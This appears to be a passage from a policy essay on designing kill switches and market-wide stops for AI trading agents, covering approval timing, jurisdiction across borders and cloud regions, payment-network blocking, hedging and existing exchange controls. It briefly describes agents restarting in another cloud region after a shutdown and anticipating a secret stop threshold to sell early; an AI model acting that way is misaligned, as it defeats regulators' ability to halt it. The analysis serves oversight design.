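If officials had to approve the stop, they would probably be too late. Most of the fall in May 2010 took less than five minutes, and in March 2020 CME's staff took about a minute to pass on a halt that had already begun. A purely automatic stop would be fast enough but could block the wrong traders. One compromise is a short automatic pause for everyone, during which officials would decide whether to allow AI orders when the market reopened. The pause would give officials a few minutes to look at the labels and give buyers time to return.

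Officials would still need to know in advance what evidence would justify keeping agents out. Another of the consortium's groups suggested a procedure for firms that could be adapted: identify the type of failure, look for observable signs of it, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and apply a control chosen beforehand. The law would also have to settle who pays when a mistaken block causes losses. Otherwise an official might hesitate to block agents, as a trader might hesitate to use a kill switch, because the firms harmed by a false alarm will complain immediately.

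### Across borders and cloud regions

A fund in Singapore could rent a model from an American company, run its agent on servers in Ireland and sell shares in London. British authorities could tell the London exchange to reject the agent's orders, but the agent could then sell related futures in Chicago, where those authorities have no jurisdiction. If agents also did much of the arbitrage between the two markets, stopping them in only one could let prices drift apart, as the prices of the E-mini and SPY did in May 2010.

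Switching off the servers would be worse. Banks may use the same cloud region for payments and customer accounts, a danger some consortium members raised. The fund could also restart its agent in another region, and orders already at the exchange might remain in the book if the exchange doesn't cancel them on disconnection.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests blocking agents at points that most transactions pass through, such as card networks and SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. Withdrawing access would work as a kill switch without anyone having to control the AI model. The post argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the networks are centralised enough to obstruct unwanted behaviour.

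This is a sensible way to stop an agent from spending money, but it works less well for trading. Payment for shares usually follows a day or more after the trade, so blocking it would not undo the price change and could leave the seller unpaid. The equivalent places to stop a trading agent are the exchange and the broker, which can reject the order itself.

The Treasury Committee wanted the government to use a law that lets regulators oversee outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The law is meant to keep those suppliers' services running, so it would not provide a stop either. By April the Treasury had not designated any company under it, though a minister said the first decisions would come in 2026.

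International agreement on a stop looks unlikely for now. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, wants more international testing of advanced models, but President Trump has rejected any global oversight of the big American AI companies, according to Lebanon24's account of Bailey's interview with Politico. Exchanges could coordinate halts without a treaty, as American exchanges do through shared rules, but somebody would still have to decide whose trigger would halt trading.

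### Hedges and early sellers

A kill switch can leave one firm half-hedged, and a market-wide stop could do this to many firms at once. All of them would want to finish their hedges when the stop ended. If 40 firms each still had to sell $25 million of futures, together they would have $1 billion to sell at that point. Exempting orders that reduce risk would help, but an exchange cannot check whether an order reduces risk when the other half of the hedge is in another market.

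Agents would also have reason to sell before the stop, as traders do before ordinary halts. A block on AI orders alone could strengthen this "magnet effect". When an exchange halts everyone, its price stays fixed until trading resumes. Under an AI-only block, people and simpler programs would keep trading while the agent's position lost value, so a firm that expected this would want its agent out of the market early.

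A learning agent might discover the threshold from experience, and a language-model agent could read the rule. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for agents to anticipate, but firms could not then plan their hedges around it, and any visible burst of AI selling might start a rush to sell before trading stops. A very short stop is better because an agent loses little if it cannot trade during the stop.

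Breeden's suggestion of building public policy goals into agents' objectives would avoid a sudden stop. A designer could, for example, penalize an agent for selling into a falling market. But a firm that did this would sell later than its rivals, usually at a worse price, so few firms would do it unless a regulator required all of them to.

### The case for relying on existing controls

Some consortium members asked whether AI trading posed any new risk compared with algorithmic trading in general. A single faulty agent mostly does not. European and British firms must already have limits and cancellation powers. These controls and exchange halts work without anyone having to understand how an agent reached its decision, define AI, or prove that AI was at fault.

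Other members replied that AI differs in scale and in being non-deterministic, meaning it can respond differently to the same input. Non-determinism weakens tests more than it weakens limits, since a hard block rejects an oversized order whether or not the system that sent it is deterministic. The consortium also discussed building circuit breakers into a firm's own system for the riskiest uses. These would avoid most identification and jurisdiction problems, because the firm knows which of its programs are agents and where they trade.

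Existing controls are weaker when agents at many firms sell together while each stays within its limits. An exchange halt will interrupt fast selling, but only after prices have fallen. Slow selling may continue uninterrupted, and it may be impossible to distinguish from a justified change in prices. An AI-only stop would also need a trigger, so it would be less effective against slow selling too.

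The Bank would learn more at first from labelling agents' orders and comparing them across firms. At its June meeting the consortium discussed voluntary reporting of what firms' AI systems produce and more standardised reports of AI incidents. Voluntary reports would probably miss the firms with most to hide, so the Bank and the FCA might eventually have to make reporting mandatory. Labelling would add to firms' costs and be imperfect for the reasons above, but a wrong label does far less harm than wrongly blocking an order during a crash.
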